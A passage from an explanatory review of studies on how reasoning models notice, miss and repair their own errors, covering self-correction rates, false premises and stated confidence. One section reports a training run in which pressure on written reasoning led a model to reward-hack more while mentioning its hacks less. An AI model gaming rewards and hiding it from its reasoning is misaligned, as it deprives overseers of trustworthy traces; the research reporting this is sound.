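Such cases were uncommon. Chen, Wu and colleagues also examined the checks that R1 and QwQ made after giving an answer. R1 corrected five wrong answers, all by changing the format. QwQ corrected none of its wrong answers and made three right ones wrong. Kang and colleagues used a program to judge each answer, so some of the corrections they counted could also be format changes.

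Better instructions helped considerably. Chen, Wu and colleagues took 62 cases in which R1 or QwQ had failed to correct a wrong answer and cut each trace just after that answer. They then told the model to look for the cause of the error, consider alternatives and adjust its strategy, and gave it examples. The models corrected 43 of the 62. However, the researchers used only answers they knew were wrong, so the result doesn't show how often the same instructions would lead a model to change a right answer to a wrong one. The models might also have corrected some of the 43 on a second attempt without the instructions.

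At least one later model behaved differently from the early reasoning models R1 and QwQ. In traces from MiniMax-M2, more self-checking went with more correct answers, which was not the case for the earlier models. It also wrote about three times as many steps per trace as R1, but it still seldom explained the cause of an error.

### Better ideas found and dropped

*AhaPro* (Guo, Qin and colleagues, 2026) tests newer models on 400 rebus puzzles, which are pictures that stand for words or phrases. One puzzle shows the letters M and A inside a large E. Gemini 3.5 Flash first considered "man-in-the-moon", then wrote a reminder to sound the clue out carefully, read it as "M A in E" and answered "Maine".

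Guo and colleagues chose rebus puzzles partly because models revise their reasoning relatively often when solving them. In a pilot study, models made 0.53 substantive revisions per puzzle, compared with 0.32 per AIME 2024 problem and 0.03 per MATH-500 problem.

For each trace, the researchers identified the first answer that the model favoured and went on to examine, and compared it with the final answer. These are the results for eight of the eleven models:

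| Model | Average trace, in characters | Wrong first answers corrected | Right first answers spoiled |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 154 | 4 of 68 (5.9%) | 0 of 6 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 105 | 5 of 42 (11.9%) | 0 of 2 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 310 | 14 of 216 (6.5%) | 2 of 37 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 1,492 | 4 of 100 (4.0%) | 3 of 73 |
| MiniMax M3 | 1,966 | 9 of 230 (3.9%) | 3 of 27 |
| Qwen 3.7 Plus | 3,847 | 20 of 203 (9.9%) | 4 of 94 |
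| Qwen 3.8 Max | 1,311 | 23 of 101 (22.8%) | 6 of 101 |
| Kimi K3 | 19,205 | 18 of 153 (11.8%) | 9 of 169 |

In total, the eleven models corrected 115 of 1,560 wrong first answers (7.4%) and changed 33 of 744 right first answers to wrong ones (4.4%).

GPT-5.5's 5.9% is weak evidence of what that model can do when it reasons at length, because Guo and colleagues set its reasoning effort to "none" and asked it to write out its reasoning in the reply. It wrote an average of 154 characters, about a sentence or two, and they could compare a first and a final answer on only 74 of the 400 puzzles. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 4.8 and MiniMax M3 also ran with their reasoning modes off. Longer traces didn't always come with a higher correction rate, though. Qwen 3.8 Max corrected about twice the share that Kimi K3 did, in traces less than a tenth as long.

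The models also abandoned some good ideas in their traces. Guo and colleagues scored each stage of the reasoning on whether the favoured answer was right, how much of the necessary evidence the model had used, and how well the answer fitted that evidence. When a revision raised the score, GPT-5.5 failed to keep the improvement in 3 of 39 cases (7.7%) and Doubao 2.1 Pro in 653 of 1,084 (60.2%), with the other models in between. An improvement could be a better reading of a clue, so the models were not always discarding the right answer.

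Noticing a problem often didn't lead to a better solution. Depending on the model, 33% to 67% of the traces with an explicitly noted conflict, such as a clue that didn't fit the answer, contained no effective revision afterwards.

Guo and colleagues tested whether the earlier reasoning kept the models from reaching the right answer. They stopped Qwen 3.7 Plus and Qwen 3.8 Max at points where each had noted a conflict but still favoured a wrong answer. The model then continued either with its earlier reasoning or with only the puzzle and a standard summary of the evidence and the conflict.

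| Model | Earlier reasoning | Kept the same wrong answer | Reached the right answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.7 Plus (60 cases) | Kept | 56.7% | 10.0% |
| Qwen 3.7 Plus (60 cases) | Removed | 25.0% | 18.3% |
| Qwen 3.8 Max (44 cases) | Kept | 47.7% | 11.4% |
| Qwen 3.8 Max (44 cases) | Removed | 9.1% | 15.9% |

Removing the earlier reasoning made both models much more likely to abandon a wrong answer, but they usually replaced it with another wrong one. Right answers increased by only five puzzles for one model and two for the other. Removing the reasoning also led the models to change more right answers to wrong ones.

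The written reasoning thus seems to commit a model to its answer, but setting that reasoning aside does not give the model the idea it missed. Sometimes the model had missed something in the image. On a set of 100 puzzles, providing a description of the image raised the accuracy of three models by 10 to 16 percentage points. A model that has misread the image can check its written logic carefully and still miss the error.

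### What the traces leave out

All these studies depend on what models write, and reflective phrases are an unreliable sign of correction. Guo and colleagues tested two ways of finding effective revisions against human judgements, using F1, a score that penalises both missed cases and false ones. Their full criteria scored 80.3%, while searching for reflective phrases alone scored 65.3%. They also caution that a model may revise its view internally without showing it in the text.

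Training can change how much a model's written reasoning reveals. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, describe a Google training run in which a penalty for reward hacking (earning a high score without doing the task as intended) was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. The share of reward hacks the model left unmentioned rose from 11.2% at the start of the run to 36.4% by the end.

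According to a passage from Google's safety report quoted in Cheng (2026), *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, this was a small run and not part of any production model. Signs of reward hacking in the model's solutions rose by 26% during the run, while hacking-related terms in its reasoning fell by 61%. In a comparable run without the pressure on the reasoning, the model kept mentioning its hacks at a roughly constant rate. If the signs in the solutions track the number of hacks, every 100 hacks at the start became 126 by the end, but the number the model mentioned fell from about 89 to 80, so someone who read only the traces would have thought hacking was declining.

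Google's figures on shortcuts show that training can make a model write less about something it is doing more often. If training discouraged expressions of doubt in a similar way, a model might flag fewer of its errors while correcting just as many. The figures don't measure how often models silently correct mistakes, though, because taking a shortcut is different from making an error. A model can exploit a loophole in its grading without making a reasoning error, and it gains nothing from an arithmetic mistake.

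## What happens to a false premise that nobody flags

A shop has three boxes of 12 mugs and sells half of the mugs at $4 each. Suppose a model works out the takings like this:

1. Three boxes of 12 hold 38 mugs.
2. Half of 38 is 19, so the shop sold 19 mugs.
3. 19 × $4 = $76.

The right answer is $72, because three boxes of 12 hold 36 mugs and half of 36 is 18. Only line 1 is miscalculated. Half of 38 is 19, and 19 times 4 is 76, so someone checking line 2 or line 3 on its own would find nothing wrong.

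### Valid steps and sound steps

In logic, a step is valid if its conclusion follows from its premises, the statements it relies on. It is sound if it is valid and its premises are true. Lines 2 and 3 are valid but unsound because both rely on the false count of 38.

Definitions of a reasoning error differ on whether they include such steps. *The Weakest Link Tells It All* (2026) counts a step as wrong if its result is factually false or if it doesn't follow from the steps it relies on. By that definition all three lines are wrong, since the shop didn't sell 19 mugs or take in $76. A checker that tested only whether each line follows from the one before would flag only line 1.

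Each line of the mug solution after the first relies on the one before it, so the false count can carry through to the answer. The main analysis in *The Weakest Link Tells It All* assumes that all reasoning without reflection or backtracking works this way, so that one error makes every later step and the final answer wrong.

A solution with more than one branch can still reach the right answer if that answer doesn't depend on the false premise. The model might count the mugs only to see whether they fit on a shelf, then never use the 38 again. It might instead take half of each box, which gives 6 mugs three times, or 18. A second slip, such as halving 38 to get 18, would cancel the first. The error also wouldn't affect the answer if the question asked only whether the shop took more than $50, since $76 and $72 are both above that.

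### How often natural errors do no harm

Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues (2026), in *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, looked for such cases among errors that recent models made themselves. GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each wrote numbered solutions to 79 physics questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard questions. Of the 237 solutions, 107 contained a false step, and 24 of those 107 (22%) still ended with the right answer. The researchers sorted the 24 by the role of the error:

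| Why the error did not spoil the answer | Solutions |
|---|---|
| It was on an exploratory branch, or the model repaired it | 8 |
| It concerned a side claim that the answer didn't need | 7 |
| It was a slip in numbers or algebra that left the requested answer unchanged | 7 |
| The argument failed, but the answer was right by luck | 2 |

One of the lucky solutions was to a problem that required counting how many values in a list fall below 14. The model's output included a faulty argument that two of the values were exactly equal. They are actually about 11.79 and 11.85, but the count was still right because both are below 14.

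The other 83 flawed solutions (78%) had wrong answers, but Yeadon and colleagues deliberately did not judge whether the first false step they recorded in each solution caused the wrong answer. The labels are also uncertain. When the human and AI annotations both named a faulty step, they named the same one only 51% of the time, and the lead author had to settle the labels for 16 of the 24 solutions in the table.

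An early false premise can affect more later steps than a late one. When Jia and Mu altered single steps, the error reached the answer in 33.5% of continuations if it came early, 27.4% if it came in the middle and 22.5% if it came late. The rate no longer fell steadily when they compared only solutions with three or four steps left. It was 29.4% for early errors, 23.1% for middle ones and 30.6% for late ones. Late errors with that many steps left tended to come from short solutions to hard problems, and difficulty mattered more than position.

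### Which earlier steps a step relies on

A checker can't object to the 19 in line 2 without knowing that it came from the 38. Mukherjee, Chinta and colleagues (2025), in *Premise-Augmented Reasoning Chains Improve Error Identification in Math Reasoning with LLMs*, make these links explicit. They define a step's premises as the smallest set of earlier steps enough to verify it. In the mug solution, line 3's only premise is line 2, because nobody needs line 1 to check that 19 mugs at $4 each cost $76.

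Mukherjee and colleagues' method, PARC, first asks a model to list the premises of every step. A model then checks each step's arithmetic on its own and its logic against its premises, without seeing the rest of the solution. Finally, a program follows the links from steps to their premises and looks for steps that passed both checks but rely on a faulty step. They call these accumulation errors, and they call a step that itself contains the mistake a native error. In the mug solution, line 1 is a native error and lines 2 and 3 are accumulation errors.

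They compared PARC with simply giving a model the question and all the steps so far and asking it to classify the latest step. The solutions came from Llama 3.1 8B, and OpenAI's o1-preview supplied the reference labels. These are the shares of steps that two checkers classified correctly in wrong solutions to GSM8K problems:

| Checker | What it saw | Correct steps | Native errors | Accumulation errors |
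|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | All steps so far | 96.8% | 60.9% | 12.0% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | Premises only | 88.8% | 75.3% | 57.5% |
| GPT-4o | All steps so far | 95.8% | 48.2% | 13.2% |
| GPT-4o | Premises only | 94.2% | 55.1% | 44.9% |

Seeing the whole solution evidently did not lead the models to connect a step with the faulty step it relied on. But the low scores of 12% and 13% partly reflect how the task labels steps. A model that calls line 2 "correct" is right about the division and is marked wrong only because the task asked it to consider the false count.

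The large gain on accumulation errors also comes mostly from automatic labeling. Once PARC has found the native error and has the links, the program can label everything that depends on it. The models still had to find the native error themselves, and the gain there was only 7 to 14 points.

Checking each step against only its premises can cause false alarms. On GSM8K solutions with no errors, Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy fell from 91.9% to 65.4%, although GPT-4o's rose from 98.3% to 99.8%. The method also depends on identifying the right premises. Llama 3.1 70B found 97.6% of the premises in GSM8K solutions, while Qwen2.5-7B found 63.5%. If the premise list for line 2 leaves out line 1, the program has no basis for flagging the 19.

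The same tests support the concern that inserted errors are easier to catch. When GPT-4o could see all the steps, it correctly classified 75.3% of them in solutions where it had inserted an error and adjusted the later steps to match, compared with 53.8% in solutions with natural errors.

### The error that shows and the error behind it

A false premise can pass several checks and then produce an obviously odd result. If the model had counted 37 mugs, half would be 18.5, and the mistake in line 1 would first become visible in line 2. *The Error You See Is Not the Error You Made* (2026) distinguishes the first visible inconsistency from its source, and concludes that looking for the first suspicious step is not enough to find the first wrong one.

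A model that repairs only the visible inconsistency leaves its source in place. *When the Chain Breaks* (Chen, Sritharan and colleagues, 2026) describes a case that a mathematics student found with ReasonDiag, the paper's tool for displaying the steps of a trace and the links between them. In a 97-step trace, the model worked through a calculation digit by digit. At one point it called for borrowing one from the thousands but did not reduce the thousands digit, which later produced impossible values such as k = 10. Each time, the model went back and adjusted earlier digits. Some of these local repairs succeeded, but the final answer still rested on the faulty borrowing.

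The model in this example detected errors, and its text would score well on any count of self-corrections. But it failed at localisation, because it never traced the impossible digits back to the borrowing step.

### False claims that support earlier ones

Lines 2 and 3 of the mug solution only reuse an earlier value. A model may also write new false claims to support an old one, including some it would reject in another setting. *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball* (Zhang, Press and colleagues, 2023) demonstrated this with ChatGPT and GPT-4, long before current reasoning models. A hallucination is a false statement that a model presents as fact.

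"How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball" tested ChatGPT and GPT-4 on 1,500 yes/no questions in three equal sets. The first set asked whether a number is prime, the second whether a US senator from a given state had attended a given college, and the third whether a list of flights connected two cities. Both models answered "yes" or "no" in their first token more than 95% of the time, then explained the answer. GPT-4 was right on only 16.6% of the questions and ChatGPT on 39.9%.

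The models justified their wrong answers with false claims. GPT-4, for example, answered that 9677 is not prime and wrote that 13 × 745 = 9677, although the product is 9685. Zhang and colleagues then asked the same model about such claims in a new session, for example whether a number was divisible by the supposed factor. GPT-4 rejected 87% of its own false claims and ChatGPT rejected 67%. A lack of knowledge can't fully explain the claims they rejected.

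These percentages don't account for false alarms. The second question was also easier than the first, because testing one proposed factor takes much less computation than deciding whether a number is prime. But that difference is part of the explanation. The first token was a guess made with too little computation for the question, and after "no", a coherent continuation had to supply a factor that didn't exist.

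With "Let's think step by step" in the prompt, the models answered every senator question correctly, and error rates fell to at most 10% on the prime number questions and 30% on the flight questions. In about 95% of GPT-4's remaining errors, the reasoning still contained a false claim that the model rejected when asked about it separately. In one flight problem, ChatGPT wrote that there were three options when there were only two, then invented a third flight to complete the list.

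Reasoning models avoid the original problem because they write their reasoning before they answer. The flight example shows that a similar problem can occur mid-trace, when a model states a conclusion before it has worked it out. Raising the temperature did not help GPT-4 or ChatGPT. This fits the account above, because sampling more randomly doesn't give the model any more computation for the first token.

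### New mistakes after old ones

Earlier errors can also make unrelated mistakes more likely, an effect Sinha and colleagues call self-conditioning. They had models keep a running sum over many turns. To separate this effect from the general difficulty of long contexts, they rewrote the conversation history so that a chosen share of the model's earlier answers was wrong, then measured its accuracy at turn 100.

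Their measure doesn't count errors that the model carries forward. Suppose the sum so far should be 200, but the history lists it as 210, and the next number is 7. An answer of 217 counts as correct because 210 plus 7 is 217. Any fall in this measure therefore comes from new mistakes.

Accuracy at turn 100 fell steadily as the share of wrong answers in the history rose. A long history by itself reduced accuracy less in larger models. Kimi K2, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-235B, each with over 200 billion parameters, were almost perfectly accurate at turn 100 when the history contained no errors, but their accuracy also fell when the researchers added errors. Sinha and colleagues suggest that models use their own history somewhat like a set of worked examples, so a history full of mistakes leads them to make more.

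Qwen3 models did not show the effect with their reasoning mode on, even when every earlier answer was wrong. One possible reason is that reinforcement learning rewards success at the task rather than a plausible continuation of the text. Another is that the set-up removed the reasoning from earlier turns, so the model reasoned afresh each turn. The reasoning traces did not refer back to the earlier answers. In models without reasoning, removing old history also reduced the effect, but telling them to verify their answers did not fully solve the problem.

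The result therefore doesn't show that a reasoning model resists errors within one long trace, where its faulty reasoning stays in the context. Von Recum and colleagues came closer to testing that with repeated insertions, which hurt a small model far more than QwQ-32B.

Errors cluster within traces. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) reports that after a step with a mistake in tracking the state of a problem, models made another such mistake on the next step 8.9% of the time, compared with 3.1% after a correct step. These figures come from ordinary traces, though, so the clustering may reflect differences in problem difficulty. A hard problem would produce more errors throughout its trace even if no error caused another.

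### A counter that stays ten too high

A follow-up experiment isolates the simpler case, in which a model only inherits a wrong value. In *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability*, Serval (2026) had Qwen3-8B process a long series of records with its reasoning mode off. For each record, the model wrote a line that included the number of records so far. In undisturbed runs of 400 records, it never got this count wrong.

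In 20 further runs, Serval changed one of the model's own lines, around the hundredth record, to make the counter 10 too high. Sixteen to twenty records later, the counter was still exactly 10 too high in all 20 runs. Each new line correctly added one to the line before, so the error carried forward as in the mug solution, but over many steps. The model did not show the contagion that Sinha and colleagues found, probably because adding one is much easier than looking up a number and adding it to a sum.

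The model could use the true count when reminded of it. When Serval put a reminder before every later message, the counter returned to the correct value in all 20 runs, usually at the next record. A single reminder after the first mistake was less reliable in a harder version, where irrelevant text before each record disrupted the counter. Of the 15 runs in which the counter went wrong, five never recovered, one recovered briefly, four recovered and later relapsed, and four recovered and stayed correct. In the remaining run, the error came too near the end to judge.

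The set-up made the model more likely to inherit the error, because the task asked it to carry the previous value forward and each record was a new turn rather than part of a single pass. The experiment also tested only one small model on one artificial task. Still, after the single reminder, the model had one correct count among many wrong ones, and in a third of the runs it continued from the wrong ones. A reasoning model that corrects a figure once, deep in a long trace, could have a similar problem if the old figure appears many times.

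Agents act on files, websites or other systems, so a wrong step can also have effects that persist outside the text. *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error* (2026) points out that the earlier tests of self-conditioning used made-up histories that weren't connected to a real environment. If an agent has saved the count of 38 to a stock file, deleting the mistake from its context leaves the file wrong and removes the only record of why it is wrong.

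*The Cost of Failure* (2026) reports that Qwen3-8B succeeded less often on simulated household tasks when failed actions and error messages filled more of its context. Harder tasks produce more failures anyway, which makes the harm from the failures themselves difficult to measure in agents, as it is in ordinary traces. The study therefore also compares runs that differ only in whether the history contains the failures.

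### Guesses that turn into facts

A model can also express doubt about a claim and later treat it as fact. Another participant in the ReasonDiag study examined a trace in which DeepSeek-R1 was asked how many at bats the New York Yankees player with the most walks in 1977 had that year. R1 introduced the statistics from memory, with phrases such as "I recall" and "but I'm not sure". It later restated them without the qualification and treated them as established in its final answer, though it had found no new evidence.

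The trace also included facts about another player, Roy White, who was a better lead, but R1 dropped that line of reasoning before making the comparison the question required.

Chen, Sritharan and colleagues compare the change to the illusory truth effect, people's tendency to believe a statement more after hearing it repeatedly. The evidence is one trace, read by one participant, so it doesn't show how often such hardening happens. There is still reason to expect it, because a model that calculates with "about 90, I think" uses 90, and the next step starts from that bare figure unless the model repeats the qualification each time.

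If the model is 60% sure of each of two remembered statistics and the answer depends on both, it should be only 36% sure of the answer, assuming the two are independent. If it leaves both doubts out of its written reasoning, it presents the answer as certain.

Hardening differs from the other cases because the model flags the weak claim when writing it. A measure of expressed doubt would detect that doubt in the right place. But the model later relies on the claim without first returning to it.

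### How much evidence an early error leaves behind

Each step that builds on a false premise is another chance to catch it, if the step includes a claim that a checker can test. Cheng, Dai and Sun (2026), in *Constraint-Anchored Reasoning Traces*, estimate how often this happens when models reason about images. They trained open vision-language models, which take both pictures and text, to write short testable statements as they reason, such as a count of the red objects in the picture. A separate component compares each statement with the image and the earlier statements.

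After the first error in the reasoning, about 81% of later testable statements were false on CLEVR, which uses computer-drawn shapes. The figure was 72% on GQA, which asks about photographs, and 58% on VCR, which asks for common-sense judgements about film scenes. On VCR, more of the later statements were about things the error did not affect.

These percentages describe the evidence available to a good checker, not how often the model noticed a conflict. On GQA, the separate component wrongly accepted about 7% of false statements, so each later statement had a 0.72 × 0.93 = 67% chance of exposing the error. If the checks were independent, three consecutive statements would all miss it only 0.33³ = 3.6% of the time. But the checks concern the same image and come from the same model, so they are not fully independent, and a worst-case allowance by Cheng and colleagues raises the figure to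 about 28%.

On their own, the models made little use of this evidence. In 65% of GQA traces with an error, every step after the first error was also wrong. That share was still 52% when the component found conflicts but the system couldn't go back, and 14% when the system could return to the last consistent point and try again. Finding the conflict helped much less than removing the text that caused it, which a model can't do in a single pass.

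The mug solution shows why the kind of check matters. Checking the division would not reveal that "The shop sold 19 mugs" is false, but comparing that statement with the boxes would.

### When the user supplies the false premise

In the examples so far, the question was correct, so the model could check its work against it. A model that writes 38 can compare it with the three boxes of 12 in the question, and a model that writes the wrong overtime rate can compare it with the rate given there. This check doesn't work when the error is in the user's message. A method such as PARC, which checks each step against earlier steps and takes the question as given, would mark the whole solution correct.

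Suppose a shopkeeper writes, "My three boxes of 12 hold 38 mugs. If I sell half at $4 each, how much do I take?" The reasoning and the reply could combine in several ways:

| In the reasoning | In the reply | Does the user learn of the error? |
|---|---|---|
| The model notices that 3 × 12 is 36 | "$72. Three boxes of 12 hold 36 mugs, not 38." | Yes |
| The model notices and uses 36 | "$72." | No |
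| The model notices but follows the user's figure | "$76." | No |
| The model never checks | "$76." | No |

The second row shows a silent recovery, in which the answer is right but the shopkeeper still wrongly believes there are 38 mugs. The last two replies are identical, although the model detected the error in only one case.

Several benchmarks test whether models challenge false premises, and their scoring focuses on what the response tells the user. *Don't Take the Premise for Granted* (2025) requires the response to identify the flaw precisely. A correct solution that never discusses the false premise fails, and so does a vague complaint that the problem is unreasonable. Only the first row would pass under this rule.

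*RPCBench* (2026) applies a similar test to requests for recommendations, with models including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Some requests contradict the user history available to the system, while others depend on information that it doesn't have. The score depends on whether the model detects the problem in its final response.

MathArena, a platform for testing language models on mathematics, asks models to prove false statements and grades their responses on a finer scale. According to *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026), a model gets two points if it says the statement is false, one if it doesn't fully go along with the statement but never says it is false, and none if it treats the statement as true. Some silent repairs therefore earn one point. But a model still gets zero whether it missed the error or noticed it in its reasoning and went along anyway.

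A model that misses the false premise has to get better at checking, while one that notices it but doesn't mention it has to learn what to report. Telling these cases apart would require scoring the reasoning and the reply separately on the same prompts.

Valid steps from true premises can't lead to a false conclusion, so any complete "proof" of a false theorem must contain a bad step or a false assumption. A model that reasons carefully will get stuck, which is a warning that something is wrong. The false mug count in the shopkeeper's question produces no such warning, because every step from 38 mugs to $76 is valid.

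*BrokenMath* (2025) suggests that the warning works less well on hard problems. It tested models on false versions of theorems from advanced competitions, generated by a language model and verified by an expert. The models were more likely to accept a false theorem when they also struggled with the original problem. One likely explanation is that a model often gets stuck on hard theorems that are true, so failing to find a proof gives it little reason to suspect the statement. Several methods made the models less likely to accept false theorems, but none eliminated the problem.

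## What models report about their own certainty

A low confidence rating could alert readers to a doubtful step even if the model doesn't say what is wrong with it. Some agent software already has models rate each step as they write, and uses the ratings to decide whether to continue, go back or abandon the attempt. This works only if the ratings fall when the model makes a mistake.

### A rating after every step

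Theron (2026), in *Language Models Steer on Injected Uncertainty Tokens*, tested this on natural errors by four open-weight, non-reasoning models. The largest was Phi-4, with 14.7 billion parameters, and the others were Mistral 7B, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1 8B. They attempted problems from GSM8K and the middle difficulty levels of MATH-500 eight times each, producing 15,200 solutions. After every step, the model wrote one percentage for its confidence that the step was correct on its own and another for its confidence that everything so far was correct.

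Theron kept only the problems that a model got right in 15% to 85% of its attempts, so that a wrong answer didn't simply mean the problem was too hard for the model. Claude Opus 5.5 then looked for the first wrong step in each solution by comparing it with the correct solution, without seeing the confidence ratings. This gave 2,017 solutions with an error and 1,821 without one. In a trial on 200 solutions with known labels, Claude identified the exact step in 85 of the 100 with errors and found no error in 97 of the 100 without errors.

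The ratings for the whole solution so far barely moved at the first error:

| Model | Solutions with an error | Average rating at the first error | Average rating in error-free solutions | Rating fell 10+ points at the error | Same fall at a comparable correct step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 489 | 95.1% | 95.5% | 1.6% | 1.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 701 | 97.2% | 99.3% | 8.7% | 4.1% |
| Mistral 7B | 761 | 99.2% | 99.8% | 0.8% | 0.3% |
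| Phi-4 | 66 | 99.9% | 100.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

The models' ratings for single steps were almost the same as their ratings for whole solutions, which is a problem in itself. If a model is 95% sure of each of six steps, given that the earlier ones are right, it should be only 74% sure of all six (0.95⁶). The models mostly repeated the step rating for the whole solution. At the first error, Qwen's rating for the whole solution was on average 9.2 points higher than its step ratings implied.

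Theron used AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, to measure how well the ratings separated right steps from wrong ones. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen wrong step has a lower rating than a randomly chosen right step, counting a tie as half. A score of 1 means perfect separation, and 0.5 means no better than chance.

Theron counted every step from the first error onwards as wrong, so later steps were more often marked wrong. Ranking steps by position alone, with later steps rated lower, would have scored between 0.69 and 0.74. To remove the effect of position, Theron compared only steps at the same position, such as third steps with third steps. The ratings for the whole solution then scored 0.537 for Qwen, 0.561 for Llama, 0.525 for Mistral and 0.500 for Phi-4. Phi-4 rated nearly everything at 100%, so almost every comparison was a tie.

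### Right answers after an error

Some of the flawed solutions still reached the right answer: 34 of 489 for Qwen (7.0%), 120 of 701 for Llama (17.1%), 72 of 761 for Mistral (9.5%) and 5 of 66 for Phi-4 (7.6%). These are natural recovery rates, but a right answer doesn't prove that the model detected the error.

Some of the steps counted as errors may also have been correct. If Claude wrongly flagged 3% of the sound solutions here, as it did in the trial, those false flags would account for about 56 of the 231 recoveries, including about 21 of Qwen's 34. Errors in the last step, however, lower the rates because the model has no steps left in which to fix them.

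### Planting doubt in the text

Theron then tested what the models would do if their ratings had fallen. Theron cut off 80 flawed solutions per model (25 for Phi-4) just after the first wrong step, set both ratings to either 95% or 10%, and had the model continue eight times from each. The errors were never in the first or last step. In another version, Theron left the ratings unchanged and added a sentence beginning with "Wait" that named the faulty step.

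Theron also repeated the tests with an extra instruction in the prompt, telling the model to re-examine its earlier steps if its rating for the whole solution fell below 50%. These are the shares of continuations that reached the right answer. The instruction applies only to the fifth column:

| Model | Own ratings | 95% | 10% | 10% with the instruction | Told which step was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
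| Qwen2.5-7B | 21.4% | 21.2% | 27.5% | 38.0% | 37.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 13.4% | 10.6% | 20.8% | 32.5% | 35.2% |
| Mistral 7B | 6.6% | 4.7% | 8.4% | 9.4% | 13.3% |
| Phi-4 | 3.0% | 2.0% | 24.5% | 38.5% | 43.0% |

Without the instruction, a 10% rating raised accuracy by 3.7 to 22.5 points compared with a 95% rating. The two versions differed only in the numbers, so the models were responding to the low rating and not just to an interruption. The size of Phi-4's gain is the least certain because it was measured on only 25 flawed solutions.

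Theron concludes that these models are held back by failing to detect errors, not by being unable to repair them. The claim about detection is well supported, but the models also had serious trouble with repair. Even when the text named the wrong step, no model reached the right answer in more than 43% of continuations, although each had solved every one of these problems at least once.

Low ratings also reduced success when the step was right. Theron cut off correct solutions at similar points and changed the ratings in the same way. With the instruction to re-examine, Llama's success rate fell from 76.2% after a 95% rating to 53.4% after a 10% rating.

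The low rating made the models reconsider right steps nearly as often as wrong ones. Theron searched the continuations for words such as "wait", "mistake" and "recalculate". With a 10% rating and the instruction, Llama used such words in 92.3% of continuations after a wrong step and 91.7% after a right one. The figures were 46.7% and 42.0% for Qwen, and 83.5% in both cases for Phi-4. Someone counting these words could have inferred the rating, but almost nothing about whether the step was correct.

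### When a warning is worth giving

Suppose a monitor flags suspicious steps, and software adds a 10% rating to each one. A share p of the flagged steps really are wrong. The low rating raises the success rate by g on wrong steps and lowers it by l on right ones, so the average change is

pg − (1 − p)l

This is positive only if

p > l / (g + l)

When Llama is given the instruction, a warning raises accuracy by 15.9 points if the flagged step is wrong and lowers it by 22.8 points if the step is correct. More than 59% of the flagged steps therefore have to be wrong for the warnings to help overall. If only 50 out of 100 flagged steps were wrong, the warnings would add about 8 right answers and lose about 11.

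The threshold varies widely between models. Gains and losses are in percentage points, and the thresholds are Theron's, calculated before rounding:

| Model | Instruction to re-examine | Gain on wrong steps (g) | Loss on right steps (l) | Share of flags that must be wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | No | 6.3 | 3.5 | 35.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Yes | 15.0 | 5.8 | 27.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | No | 10.2 | 13.0 | 56.0% |
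| Llama 3.1 8B | Yes | 15.9 | 22.8 | 58.9% |
| Mistral 7B | No | 3.7 | 7.6 | 67.3% |
| Mistral 7B | Yes | 2.5 | 11.0 | 81.4% |
| Phi-4 | No | 22.5 | 18.1 | 44.6% |
| Phi-4 | Yes | 35.0 | 9.1 | 20.5% |

Phi-4's threshold of 20.5% is uncertain, because Theron tested the model on only 18 correct solutions and the 9.1-point loss could be due to chance. The gains are also measured against a 95% rating rather than against unaltered text. Llama did somewhat better with its own ratings than with the 95% rating, so measuring against its own ratings would shrink its gain without the instruction from 10.2 to 7.4 points. If the loss stayed the same, its threshold would rise from 56% to about 64%.

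Drops in Llama's ratings of its own certainty would be a poor way to detect errors. The rating fell by at least 10 points at 8.7% of first errors and at 4.1% of comparable correct steps. Suppose 100 out of 1,000 steps are wrong. At these rates, flagging every such drop would catch about 9 of the wrong steps but also flag about 37 of the 900 correct ones, so only about a fifth of the flagged steps would be wrong.

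False alarms also add up over a long solution. If a monitor wrongly flags 5% of correct steps and the first error comes at step six, the monitor has a 23% chance of raising a false alarm before the error occurs.

### Failing to notice, or failing to report

The flat ratings have at least two possible explanations. The models may not have registered the errors at all, or they may have registered them without this affecting the percentages. Theron leaves this open and suggests two tests. One is to show a model its own steps in a fresh prompt and ask it to judge them, which would show whether it can recognise the error once it is no longer writing the solution. The other is to compare the stated percentages with the probabilities the model gave to the tokens of each step.

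Research on token probabilities has produced mixed results. *Stabilizing Efficient Reasoning with Step-Level Advantage Selection* (2026) ranked steps in 8,000 solutions written by a 1.5-billion-parameter model, using the average log-probability of each step's tokens. The ranking was compared with one from a separate model trained to score reasoning steps, and it scored 0.90 on nDCG, a measure of agreement where 1 is perfect. However, nDCG can be high even for a poor ranking if most steps have similar scores, and the separate model can itself be wrong about a step.

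*Entropy trajectory shape predicts LLM reasoning reliability* (2026) compared token probabilities with whether the model was right and found a correlation of only 0.166. The usual ways of converting these probabilities to confidence scores gave values above 0.8 for both right and wrong answers, so replacing the model's stated percentage with token probabilities may leave much the same overconfidence. Sampling five answers and measuring how far they agreed gave a much wider spread of scores, but this requires more than a single pass.

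The best reason to suspect the percentage format is evidence from models' activations. In *The Knowing-Saying Gap* (2026), a probe detected inserted errors almost perfectly in five models whose stated confidence was a poor guide to those errors. The models therefore contained some information about the errors that their percentages did not reflect. Theron studied natural errors, which may leave a weaker signal, so this explanation may not apply to those results.

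### Disowning a word

A model with an internal sign of an error would still need a way to report it. Studies of introspection, the ability to observe one's own internal states, test whether models can make such reports. Researchers disagree even about human introspection, which some link closely to consciousness and others consider an elaborate illusion, according to Quanta Magazine's *New Research Tests Whether AI Models Know Their Own Thoughts* (2026).

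In 2025, Jack Lindsey, a researcher at Anthropic, tested Claude models by inserting concepts into their activations, a method described in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*. To get a pattern for "bread", Lindsey recorded a model's activations just before it replied to "Tell me about bread" and subtracted its average activations for other words. Lindsey could then add the difference to the model's activations in an unrelated conversation.

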